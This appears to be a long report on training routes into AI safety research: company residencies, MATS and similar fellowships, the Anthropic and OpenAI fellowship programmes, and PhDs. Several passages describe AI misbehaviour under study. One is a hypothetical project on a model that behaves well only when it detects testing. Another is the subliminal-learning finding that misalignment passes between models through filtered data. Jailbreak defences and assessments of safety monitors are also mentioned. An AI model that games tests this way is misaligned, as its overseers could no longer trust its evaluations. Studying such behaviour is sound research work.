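Job adverts are similarly limited because they describe the person an employer wants without explaining how anyone becomes that person. *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) examined 79 postings for responsible AI jobs from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. It sorted the jobs into seven occupations, including engineer, manager and policy analyst, and shows that employers were creating these roles.

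The clearest example of structured training inside companies that buy AI comes from Anthropic, which sells it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers* describes the Claude Frontier Academy, which copies the way hospitals train doctors. Employers such as Morgan Stanley, Novo Nordisk and Commonwealth Bank of Australia nominate engineers. The engineers first spend several days on a simulated project, which includes a security review, and take a graded practical exam. Each then leads a real deployment of Claude at their own organisation for 12 weeks, with help from Anthropic's engineers, before a final assessment.

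A bank or hospital could use the same sequence to train people in safety by having them test a real system for dangerous failures instead of launching one. The Academy itself trains people to deploy AI systems. Anthropic also has an interest in those deployments going ahead, so it is not well placed to judge whether an engineer should have recommended against one.

Anthropic's Claude Corps will place 1,000 fellows in American charities for a year, each with a salary of $85,000 and five hours of AI training a week, according to UK Fundraising's *Anthropic launches $150mn Claude Corps fellowship to place AI-trained workers* (2026). The training covers how to use Claude in a charity's work. A fellow at a food bank might notice that the model gives bad advice about who qualifies for help, but the programme doesn't teach her to investigate why.

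There is a stronger argument for placements in policy offices, though hardly more evidence. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy. They thought much of this knowledge was tacit and came from mentors and internships in government. MATS's report therefore recommends placing people in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. It gives no results from such placements, and the advice is based on its governance interviews, which were the smaller part of the total. A year in a congressional office would teach someone about legislation rather than how to run experiments on models, so it suits people heading for governance work better than future technical researchers.

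### Where training on the job breaks down

People who learn inside one company can end up with narrow skills. An engineer may spend a year learning to run probes in Google's serving code, and much of that knowledge may be of little use elsewhere. She may also get little practice at choosing research questions. The applied interpretability team invited new hires to argue about its direction, but its leaders would usually make the final decision.

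AI tools could make this narrowness a bigger disadvantage. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experiments. But the interviewees also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they could tell when the tool had designed something badly. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Experience in a large production codebase may therefore stay valuable even if the ability to write code by hand becomes less so.

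Product deadlines also take time away from training. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention companies prioritising other AI development over responsible AI work. A trainee on such a team may spend the weeks before a release fixing whatever blocks the launch, and never return to the experiment she was meant to learn from. Shah said that Google DeepMind cares about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, because each takes so long. This limits how many changes a newcomer gets to work on from start to finish.

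Good candidates can miss out on this training for reasons unrelated to their ability. Some of the larger organisations in the MATS study had the capacity to take more people, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring. Other organisations could not take more because they had too few supervisors.

Outsiders also have few ways to check how good the training is. OpenAI chooses and trains its residents, judges their final presentations and decides whom to keep. If a team has poor standards, a resident may learn those standards and still get a job. Other researchers can look for mistakes in a published paper, but employees can't publish everything they do, and a change to a production system may leave nothing for outsiders to read. Future employers can ask for a reference, and MATS found that they put a lot of weight on one from a researcher they trust, but this helps them judge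 the person rather than the programme.

Outsiders have begun to check the companies' safety work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study or test AI systems, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. If they found that a monitor misses obvious attacks, for example, the people who built it could learn from that. But the assessments cover OpenAI's systems, and nobody has announced a similar check on how an AI company trains its safety staff.

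## Independent research fellowships

An independent research fellowship gives a newcomer a mentor, a stipend and a few months to work on a research project without taking a job at an AI company. MATS, a charity whose name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, runs the best-documented one. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

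The current cohort started on 28 September 2026 and will spend ten weeks in Berkeley and London, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. It is the first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year. Besides the monthly $5,000 stipend and $8,000 for computing, MATS pays for housing, meals and travel. The winter 2027 cohort will last 12 weeks. Its fellows will receive $6,400 a month, and those on technical projects will also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

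Fellows would often accept a lower stipend. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2023, the average respondent would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have done so for nothing. MATS and its partner AI Safety Support then cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. MATS acknowledged that the survey missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, but the answers still fit Becker's account of general training.

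### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS chooses the mentors first. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to have about 80 places. When choosing mentors a year earlier, MATS considered how much each mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts it trusted thought of the work, and what the mentor would otherwise do with the time. That year, 95% of the mentors said an extra fellow would take time away from their own projects.

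For winter 2027, MATS asks applicants for their background, written answers and two referees, and gives them a 20-minute reasoning test. People who want to run experiments on models then take one or two standard tests of research taste and coding. Those who get through apply to streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors may interview applicants or set them a trial task. The mentors rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer. MATS selects about 4–7% of applicants.

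In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a recent graduate describes getting into the autumn cohort with papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning on their CV. They scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores posted online. They wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, and eight turned them down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes, mostly about a paper they had received the day before. They thought the research proposal in their application had won them the interview. The whole application took them 35 to 40 hours.

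Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process. He judges applicants on a small piece of research. He wants them to find a hypothesis about how a model works, look for evidence for and against it, and write it up clearly. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*, he says his ideal application teaches him something new.

### The selection score

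*MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026) is the fullest public account of how MATS scores applicants. It names no author and isn't on MATS's website. Whoever wrote it had applicants' scores, mentors' evaluations and survey answers from several cohorts, so it probably came from someone working with MATS. But the publisher is unconfirmed, so its figures are less reliable than those MATS publishes under its own name.

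According to the analysis, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally. A language model graded their materials against written criteria. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work on models, the grades went into this formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

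Suppose an applicant scores 80 for research skills, 70 for machine learning engineering, 60 for software engineering, 90 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. (These numbers are invented and out of 100; the real score ran from 0 to 4.) Her technical execution score is 35 + 18 + 18 = 71, and her overall score is 40 + 24.85 + 10.5 = 75.35.

That assumes her research experience directly matches the streams she applied to. If it is only adjacent, the formula multiplies her research score by 0.85, which reduces it to 68 and her overall score to 69.35. If it is distant, the multiplier is 0.60 and her overall score falls to 59.35. Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors, who made about 120 offers, so the score she needed depended on the other applicants.

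The score predicted the mentors' choices moderately well. One part of the analysis, *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, covers 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors. They include people who got through on their scores, special cases, and people whom MATS added to top up the pool. If you pick one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the first has the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for all empirical applicants is 82%, but that is partly circular because people with low scores rarely reached a mentor.

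The formula's weights were chosen by judgement. *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tests them by finding the weights that best predict which applicants mentors ranked. The best-fitting weights are 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and zero for machine learning engineering. They predict the rankings only slightly better than the original weights, and only 65 applicants in the sample had been ranked, so the zero doesn't show that machine learning engineering is useless. Its score may overlap with the other technical scores.

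Predicting whom mentors want is also easier than predicting who will do good research. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. The analysis summarises this as "at most ~25%", which doesn't match these figures. A general programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

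This doesn't quite show that programming skill is unimportant. Mentors evaluate only the people who were admitted, most of whom can already program well. In winter 2023–24, 40% of fellows had perfect scores on the test, compared with 15% of applicants. Because so many fellows had the top score, the test could do little to distinguish between them.

### From project idea to presentation

Fellows have more say over their projects in some streams than in others. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows spend about a week trying out ideas, then submit their preferences and get a project in the second week. The researcher who pitched the project becomes the primary mentor and makes the main decisions at each milestone. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor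 offers wide latitude, meets the fellow for half an hour twice a week, and tells the fellow not to expect help debugging code.

Fellows write a research plan about halfway through the programme. According to an older MATS page, *Program Overview*, the plan should cover the threat model, the theory of change and the deliverables. For example, a fellow's threat model might be that an AI model behaves well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. Her theory of change might be that if she finds a way to detect this, companies could check for it before a release. Her deliverables might be a set of test questions and the code to run them. Writing the plan makes her explain why anyone would use the result, and gives her mentor a chance to object before she has spent the whole programme on it.

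Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Over a ten-week, full-time fellowship of about 400 hours, that comes to at least ten hours of meetings, or 2.5% of the fellow's time. At the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group in Berkeley, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not uncommon, and fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

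MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week. They help fellows plan, get past obstacles and meet deadlines. They don't need a background in AI safety. MATS says one of its London managers spent ten years as an actuary. A research manager can notice that a fellow has spent two weeks fixing a dataset the project doesn't need, even without being an expert in the subject. The mentor can then use the weekly hour to discuss the research.

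In winter 2023–24, the median fellow estimated that research management had increased what they accomplished by 10%, and the median mentor gave the same figure. Fellows also thought they had improved by 1.9 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth, 1.4 in research taste and 1.3 in constructing a theory of change. These gains are self-reported, so they have the same weakness as ARENA's self-ratings. But it is plausible that taste would improve less than breadth, since ten weeks is barely enough time to find out whether one choice of project was good.

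Fellows present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS expects projects on the empirical track to produce something other people can use, such as a paper, a set of evaluations, an open-source tool or a technical report.

### Mentors from AI companies

MATS is independent in that a charity runs it, philanthropists fund it and it has no financial stake in the AI industry. But many of the mentors who supervise its fellows work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. According to MATS, Anthropic ran a session for summer 2026 at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitched projects.

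Fellows whose mentors work at AI companies get some of what a resident gets. A mentor who works on a frontier model can tell a fellow which problems the company hasn't solved and which methods it has already tried, as far as confidentiality allows. Some mentors can also get fellows better resources. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, credits his mentor with arranging access to more models and a lot of computing power. But a fellow doesn't join the mentor's team as an employee and can't expect to work in its production code.

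It also gives people a second way to reach the same company's researchers. The graduate who joined the OpenAI stream had earlier been rejected from OpenAI's own safety fellowship. Mentors' employers may also influence which questions fellows study, even if the supervision is good.

### The extension

MATS fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. They need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and reviewers assess their milestone work without knowing whose it is. MATS accepts about 80% of extension applicants, and reports that 75 of 98 fellows in one recent cohort continued. The extension stipend for winter 2027 is $7,680 a month.

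In its January 2026 guide for applicants, MATS estimates that fellows as a group spend about 60% of their time in the extension. They work more independently during this period, usually with less help from their mentor.

MATS studied an earlier, four-month version that 36 fellows completed in July 2024. Almost all had wanted to continue because they had only just built up momentum in the ten-week programme and were far from publishable results. About three quarters published something by the end, though some published a blog post or code rather than a paper. Fellows found research managers more helpful than in the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. The follow-up reached only 18 people, so the proportions are only rough.

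### What alumni think they gained

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a MATS survey about what had happened to them since the programme. The unsigned selection analysis includes a page on this survey, which uses 106 of the responses. Its table counts how many people named each way in which MATS had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---:|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
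| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skills are at the top of the table, although the accompanying text says that connections and a stronger CV dominate and that people named skills less often. The text makes more sense if one groups the CV, connections and references together, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skills. Some respondents must have chosen more than one answer, so these figures count mentions rather than people.

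Alumni seem to have valued the training, but valued being able to prove themselves to employers at least as much. The two are hard to separate, since a fellow who learns to run better experiments may also get a better reference. The survey can't show how much people learned, and alumni who were doing well were probably more likely to answer.

### Organisations that alumni founded

MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations or research teams, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was a fellow in winter 2022–23 under Evan Hubinger, the mentor from MATS's first trial. Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He argues that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them watch each other work before committing to anything.

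Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, was also in one of Hubinger's streams. While there, he became interested in how a model's abilities develop during training. He later helped organise two conferences, which led to the research agenda Timaeus now pursues.

MATS chose these testimonials for its own website, so they are examples of its best results. But Hobbhahn gives a specific reason why a shared office could help people start an organisation, and an online course of a few hours a week would help less. He has since become a MATS mentor. From autumn 2026, MATS also has a track specifically for people who want to found organisations.

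### How other fellowships differ

SPAR is part-time and remote, so people can try research with a mentor before giving up a job or a degree. MATS recommends it as preparation, and at least one MATS fellow did a SPAR project first. But participants don't share an office, so they can't ask somebody nearby why an experiment failed.

LASR Labs in London puts people into small teams that each write a paper under a supervisor. Participants practise sharing code and dividing up work, which they may not do in an individual project. But a future employer may find it harder to tell who had the ideas.

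The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley is more like MATS. Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers, runs it. When MATS cut its stipend to $30 an hour, Constellation chose the same rate for its own winter programmes. The two fellowships also draw on some of the same people. One MATS fellow from that winter would otherwise have done Astra. ERA runs full-time fellowships in Cambridge and covers governance as well as technical research.

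GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, gives fellows more control over their topic than many MATS streams do. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers three months in London to work on a project of the fellow's choice, along with seminars and question sessions with experts. Fellows get practice at choosing a research question, though someone new to the field could easily choose a poor one.

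### Where fellowships break down

In a ten-week fellowship, a fellow who gets a project in week two and submits a plan in week five has about five weeks left to run the main experiments, interpret them and prepare a presentation. This gives her a good reason to choose a question that will produce a clear result quickly. If her first idea fails in week six, she may have to present whatever she has, whereas a researcher with more time would start again.

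MATS's new Residency will support researchers for longer, from 6 to 24 months. MATS says that some basic problems in AI safety require years of sustained work. The Residency isn't a job on an AI company's team. The first residents should start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

Longer projects won't make up for fellows' lack of production experience. Fellows mostly write research code, which has to work for a few people for a few months. Some of the 2024 extension fellows asked for more help with storing experimental results, managing software within a team and using reinforcement learning to train language models. Many also worried about jobs that required three to five years of engineering experience. A few workshops can improve fellows' habits but can't replace years of engineering work.

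A fellowship also gives employers only weak evidence that someone can work unsupervised. A good paper might come from a fellow who found the question and fixed the project when it went wrong, or from one who competently carried out a mentor's idea. Both are useful, but an organisation that needs someone to lead a new project should care about the difference. AI coding agents make independence harder to judge, because finished code is now weaker evidence of what its author could do alone.

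Mentors' evaluations may fail to distinguish a fellow who executes well but chooses poor questions from one with the opposite problem. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on several qualities, but in the selection analysis, mentors who rated a fellow highly on one quality tended to rate them highly on all of them. A single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the ratings.

Mentors can also be optimistic about what fellows will do next. In winter 2023–24, mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. Many fellows from that cohort went on to the extension. About five months after it ended, MATS followed up with 18 people and found that three were unemployed. It found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier AI company's safety team and succeeded. This doesn't prove the mentors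 wrong, because the follow-up was small, jobs were scarce, and fellows may have been capable of getting an offer without receiving one. MATS thought some fellows had lacked a backup plan, while others had struggled to move from a supervised programme to industry or still needed stronger technical skills.

The extension provides better evidence because fellows have to keep a project going with less supervision. An employer could learn more by asking what a fellow changed after the mentor stepped back, and why, than by counting papers.

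## Fellowships that AI companies run for outsiders

When an AI company runs its own fellowship, its researchers supervise the projects, so the company can judge each fellow's contribution directly instead of inferring it from a finished paper. The Anthropic Fellows Program is the best-documented example. OpenAI's equivalent started only in September 2026.

### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

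Anthropic's pilot lasted six months, and later cohorts have lasted four. The company aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical people who wanted to move into AI safety. Anthropic researchers had already completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, so the programme formalised an existing practice.

Applicants for the 2026 cohorts went through reference checks, technical tests, interviews and a research discussion. Constellation, which also runs the Astra Fellowship, managed the applications. Fellows had to be fluent in Python but didn't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows, so they needed an existing right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, which excluded capable people from most of the world.

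Mentors pitch the projects, but fellows have to work out the specifics. For example, a mentor might propose testing whether a company can filter unwanted traits out of its training data. The fellow would still have to decide which traits to test, which models to use and what result would show that the filter had failed.

Fellows have weekly research meetings and talk to their mentors on Slack, according to *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, the launch announcement. They work remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley or London, and can visit Anthropic's offices. The computing budget is about $60,000 over the four months, and fellows aim to produce public work, usually a paper.

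### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others used their Anthropic fellowship to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Their mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works outside the company, so a company fellow can have an external supervisor.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue a list of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes picks cats far more often than before the training.

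Anthropic reports that misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals the developers didn't intend, can spread from a "teacher" model to a "student" model trained on text the teacher wrote, even when that text is strictly filtered. This happened only when the two models shared the same base model. The finding matters because AI companies often train models on text that other models wrote.

The fellows didn't need Anthropic's internal systems for this. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's public interface, and used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Most of the difficulty was in designing the experiment. A trainee on such a project has to check that no mention of cats got through the filter, measure how often the student model picked cats before training, and consider whether the result depends on some detail of the set-up.

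Nief and colleagues found that it does. To train open models, they and the original team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts the thin matrices B and A. The rank r sets how thin they are, and α controls the size of the correction. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

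The original team used rank 8. Nief and colleagues tried many ranks and found that the effect usually grew stronger, then weaker, as the rank increased. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given that prompt again, but in only 12.9% without it. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

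Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is good for the open models they tested. But the original team had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues couldn't examine because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training interface works. Fellows who rely on public interfaces have the same limitation.

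This later work doesn't make the project poor training, because the fellows published enough for other researchers to repeat the experiment and find its limits. Employees whose work stays inside the company seldom get such correction.

### The open-source circuit tools

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski's project involved much more engineering. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had developed a way to trace the internal steps that lead a model to a particular answer, but nobody had released software for it. The two fellows wrote an open-source version, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic as mentors. Decode Research, an outside group, connected it to a website where people can explore the results without writing code. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release on 29 May, about eleven weeks after the pilot's planned start.

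A model's steps are hard to trace because a single neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train an extra network, called a transcoder, which re-expresses part of the model's computation as features with more specific meanings. To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model might use one feature for Jordan and another for basketball. The software draws a graph showing the features and how strongly each affects the others.

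To find the direct effect of one feature on another, the software multiplies the first feature's activation by the weight of the connection between them:

A = a × w

Suppose the Jordan feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to the basketball feature has a weight of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). The Jordan feature then adds 2 to the basketball feature's input.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works backwards from a chosen feature and calculates the direct effect of every earlier feature on it in one pass. This is possible because the method holds some parts of the computation fixed, including the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. An older approach switched off each feature in turn and ran the model again, so 10,000 active features would have needed 10,000 runs.

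Memory was another problem, because the transcoders are often much larger than the model. The fellows kept a large part of them on disk and loaded it only when needed. Their tool can therefore handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

Users can also change a feature's value and see whether the answer changes. If someone switches off the Jordan feature and the model is still just as likely to answer "basketball", the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. Even a graph that passes this test can't show why the model attended to one word more than another, because the method holds attention fixed. The transcoders are also imperfect copies of the computation, so some of what drives an answer may remain unexplained.

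Hanna and Piotrowski had a teacher who had already made the method work, which is what Collins's physicists needed. They also had to write software that strangers could use, which is closer to production work than most fellowship projects are. But a research tool doesn't have to respond quickly to millions of users, and nobody loses service if it crashes.

Other researchers have taken up the tool. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as the open-source reference implementation, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds on the same approach to study models that handle images. Hanna and Ameisen have also studied together whether language models plan rhymes in advance. The *circuit-tracer* paper lists Piotrowski at Anthropic and Hanna at the University of Amsterdam.

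### What happened to the fellows

Anthropic has published several sets of results, and they don't all measure the same thing. *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship* (Blockchain News, 2025) reports the earliest set, which Anthropic posted on 11 December 2025. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a range for job offers. The other figures come from Anthropic's application pages.

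| Date | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic | Fellows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80% published papers | 40% joined full-time | First cohort |
| January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Previous cohorts |
| June 2026 (Rumage) | Over 80% produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer | First cohort for papers; previous cohorts for offers |
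| By October 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined full-time | All fellows for output; past cohorts for jobs |

The difference between 80% and 65% doesn't show whether quality fell. The first figure covers one cohort that had finished, while the second appears to cover everyone who has taken part, including people who are still working on their projects or waiting to publish. "Published work" could also include tools and blog posts that wouldn't count as papers. If so, the share of fellows who write papers may have fallen by more than 15 percentage points.

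The job figures are also hard to compare. One advert for the 2026 cohorts says over 40% of fellows received an offer, while a fuller text from Anthropic about the same cohorts says over 40% of the first cohort joined. Both could be true if nearly everyone accepted, but a fellow who declined would count only towards the first figure.

The first cohort was also small. If it had the 10 to 15 fellows that Anthropic planned, "over 40%" means five to seven people. If 5 of 12 joined (42%), the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 15% to 72%, so a later figure of 35% is no evidence of a change.

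The 35% hiring rate applies to fellows from past cohorts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 200 participants that includes. If it includes all of them, the rate gives 70 hires. If a hypothetical 60 were still in the programme, the rate would apply to 140 people and give 49 hires. Both published figures are minimums, so the true number could be higher than either result.

Even without a reliable total, the programme clearly matters to Anthropic's recruitment. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that the programme and MATS were probably the company's main recruiting pipelines for safety roles. He was in a good position to know, though he gave no numbers and was encouraging people to apply.

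Some readers who replied to Hubinger questioned whether all the fellows' research was about safety. One objected to two early papers, one showing that models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer, and another describing a way to train models without labelled answers, which the reader thought would mainly make AI more capable. Another reader agreed that one of the papers had ended up mostly outside safety and said the other served both safety and capabilities, but thought this proportion was reasonable because research often turns out differently than planned. Anthropic's publication rate doesn't distinguish safety papers from other papers.

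The figures are still harder to interpret because the programme has tracks outside safety, which according to Rumage now include economics and policy. Anthropic gives a count of more than 200 on its safety page but doesn't state there whether this includes fellows from the other tracks.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI describes its fellowship as a pilot to support independent safety research and develop new talent. It lasts nearly five months. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. They must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, but they do not have access to OpenAI's internal systems.

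OpenAI's terms are very close to Anthropic's. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts that Anthropic offered. Constellation handles enquiries from OpenAI's applicants too, so fellows from the two rival companies may work in the same building. OpenAI's programme is somewhat broader. It includes ethics and privacy among its priorities and invites social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction to apply.

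There are no results yet to compare with Anthropic's, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the fellows' names.

The announcement attracted attention partly because of its timing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI posted it at 12:12 pm on 6 April, hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved its AGI-readiness team and its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings.

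OpenAI had closed those two teams in May and October 2024. In February 2026 it also disbanded the Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as superalignment's successor. OpenAI hadn't publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web published its article.

The timing, which Farrow pointed out, doesn't prove that OpenAI created the fellowship to deflect criticism. OpenAI had to find mentors, write an application form and arrange office space first, so it had probably planned the programme well before that morning. It could still have chosen the day with the article in mind.

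Losing safety staff would matter more to trainees than the timing. Fellows without internal access can't replace employees who test unreleased models or change production systems, and they rely on those employees for supervision. OpenAI still has safety researchers who can mentor; its safety team also runs a stream at MATS. If OpenAI let that group shrink, the fellowship would get worse too.

### What Google DeepMind does instead

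Google DeepMind doesn't appear to run a comparable safety fellowship, but its researchers often mentor in other organisations' programmes, including MATS. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month fellowship in Cape Town on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. AI Safety South Africa ran it for 10 fellows and accepted about 1 in 100 applicants. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere.

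In this arrangement, Google DeepMind's researchers can get to know promising people through a fellowship that another organisation runs. Fellows who want a broader view of the field can learn from academics in the same cohort.

In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million for research on what happens when millions of AI systems interact. Its partners include Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The grants suit people who can already run a project. A beginner would still need a supervisor, and might find one by joining a grant winner's team.

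### A four-month hiring trial

A four-month fellowship at 40 hours a week gives an employer nearly 700 hours of a candidate's work to judge, whereas an ordinary series of interviews gives it a few hours with each candidate. A mentor can see whether a fellow checks for bugs when a result looks too good, and whether she changes her mind when the data go against her. Anthropic is open about using its programme to assess potential employees. It advertised for people who would be interested in a full-time job and said that doing well might show that a fellow would fit in, but it did not promise anyone an offer.

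The trial is more informative about research jobs than about implementation jobs. A fellow who has spent four months on open models hasn't shown that she can change Claude's training code without breaking something. OpenAI's residents, by contrast, are employees during their trial and work in the company's own code. A fellow also learns less than a resident about her possible employer. She can ask her mentor what the job is like, but she can't see the internal systems she would work on.

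Fellows' research sometimes reaches production. Anthropic credits a fellow with a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The method can block a whole class of similar attacks after being given only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the work a key component of the safeguards it deployed under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections for more capable models. The company doesn't say whether the fellow helped build the production version, so it isn't clear how much the fellow learned about implementation.

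Fellows take a bigger risk than the company. According to Rumage's figures, at least half of each cohort finishes without an offer from Anthropic. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere but doesn't say how many, so the programme has no published placement rate. A student who returns to a degree may lose little, but an engineer who gave up a permanent job could be left without a salary, even if she wrote a good paper.

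A fellow whose project fails in the third month may have handled the failure well, but because she has no paper, her mentor may be the only person who can tell another employer that she did.

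## PhDs and university research groups

A doctorate trains people by having them produce original research, write it up as a thesis and defend it to examiners. They work in a university research group with a supervisor, other students and researchers who already have doctorates. A student whose project fails after a few months still has years to try another.

### How a doctorate trains a researcher

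Universities often admit a PhD student before anyone has agreed on a project. According to *Work With Us*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, whose faculty include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, prospective PhD students apply to Berkeley's ordinary graduate programmes. They can mention CHAI, but the centre can't review their applications and discusses supervision only after Berkeley has admitted them. At least three of the 20 PhD students listed in CHAI's *Our People* had previously been interns there.

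The SAINTS centre at the University of York trains PhD students in yearly cohorts with shared courses. Applicants need neither a supervisor nor a research proposal. According to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*, academics first assess anonymised applications, then invite the best candidates to a day of interviews and round-table discussions, where they look at how candidates collaborate. Students settle on a project with their supervisors after accepting an offer.

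A new student often starts with a small question from the supervisor's own research. For example, she might check whether a published method for detecting lies in one language model also works on another. Because the supervisor chose the question, the student mainly learns to run the experiment and write it up. For later papers, she proposes the questions and the supervisor criticises them. The thesis then has to make a longer argument, which at York runs to 80,000 words.

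She also submits her papers to conferences and journals, where researchers outside the group look for weaknesses. A reviewer might suspect that her lie detector only picks up on length, because the false statements in the test set are longer than the true ones. She would have to match the lengths and run the test again, and the result might disappear. Peer review is slow, and reviewers often disagree. At the end of the PhD, examiners question her about the whole thesis, including why she pursued one question and dropped another.

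### What several years allow

A PhD is long enough for a student to change fields partway through, which a fellowship of a few months is too short to allow. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind began his doctorate in 2014, working on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs automatically). He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after he became convinced that building safe AI was important, and finished in 2020.

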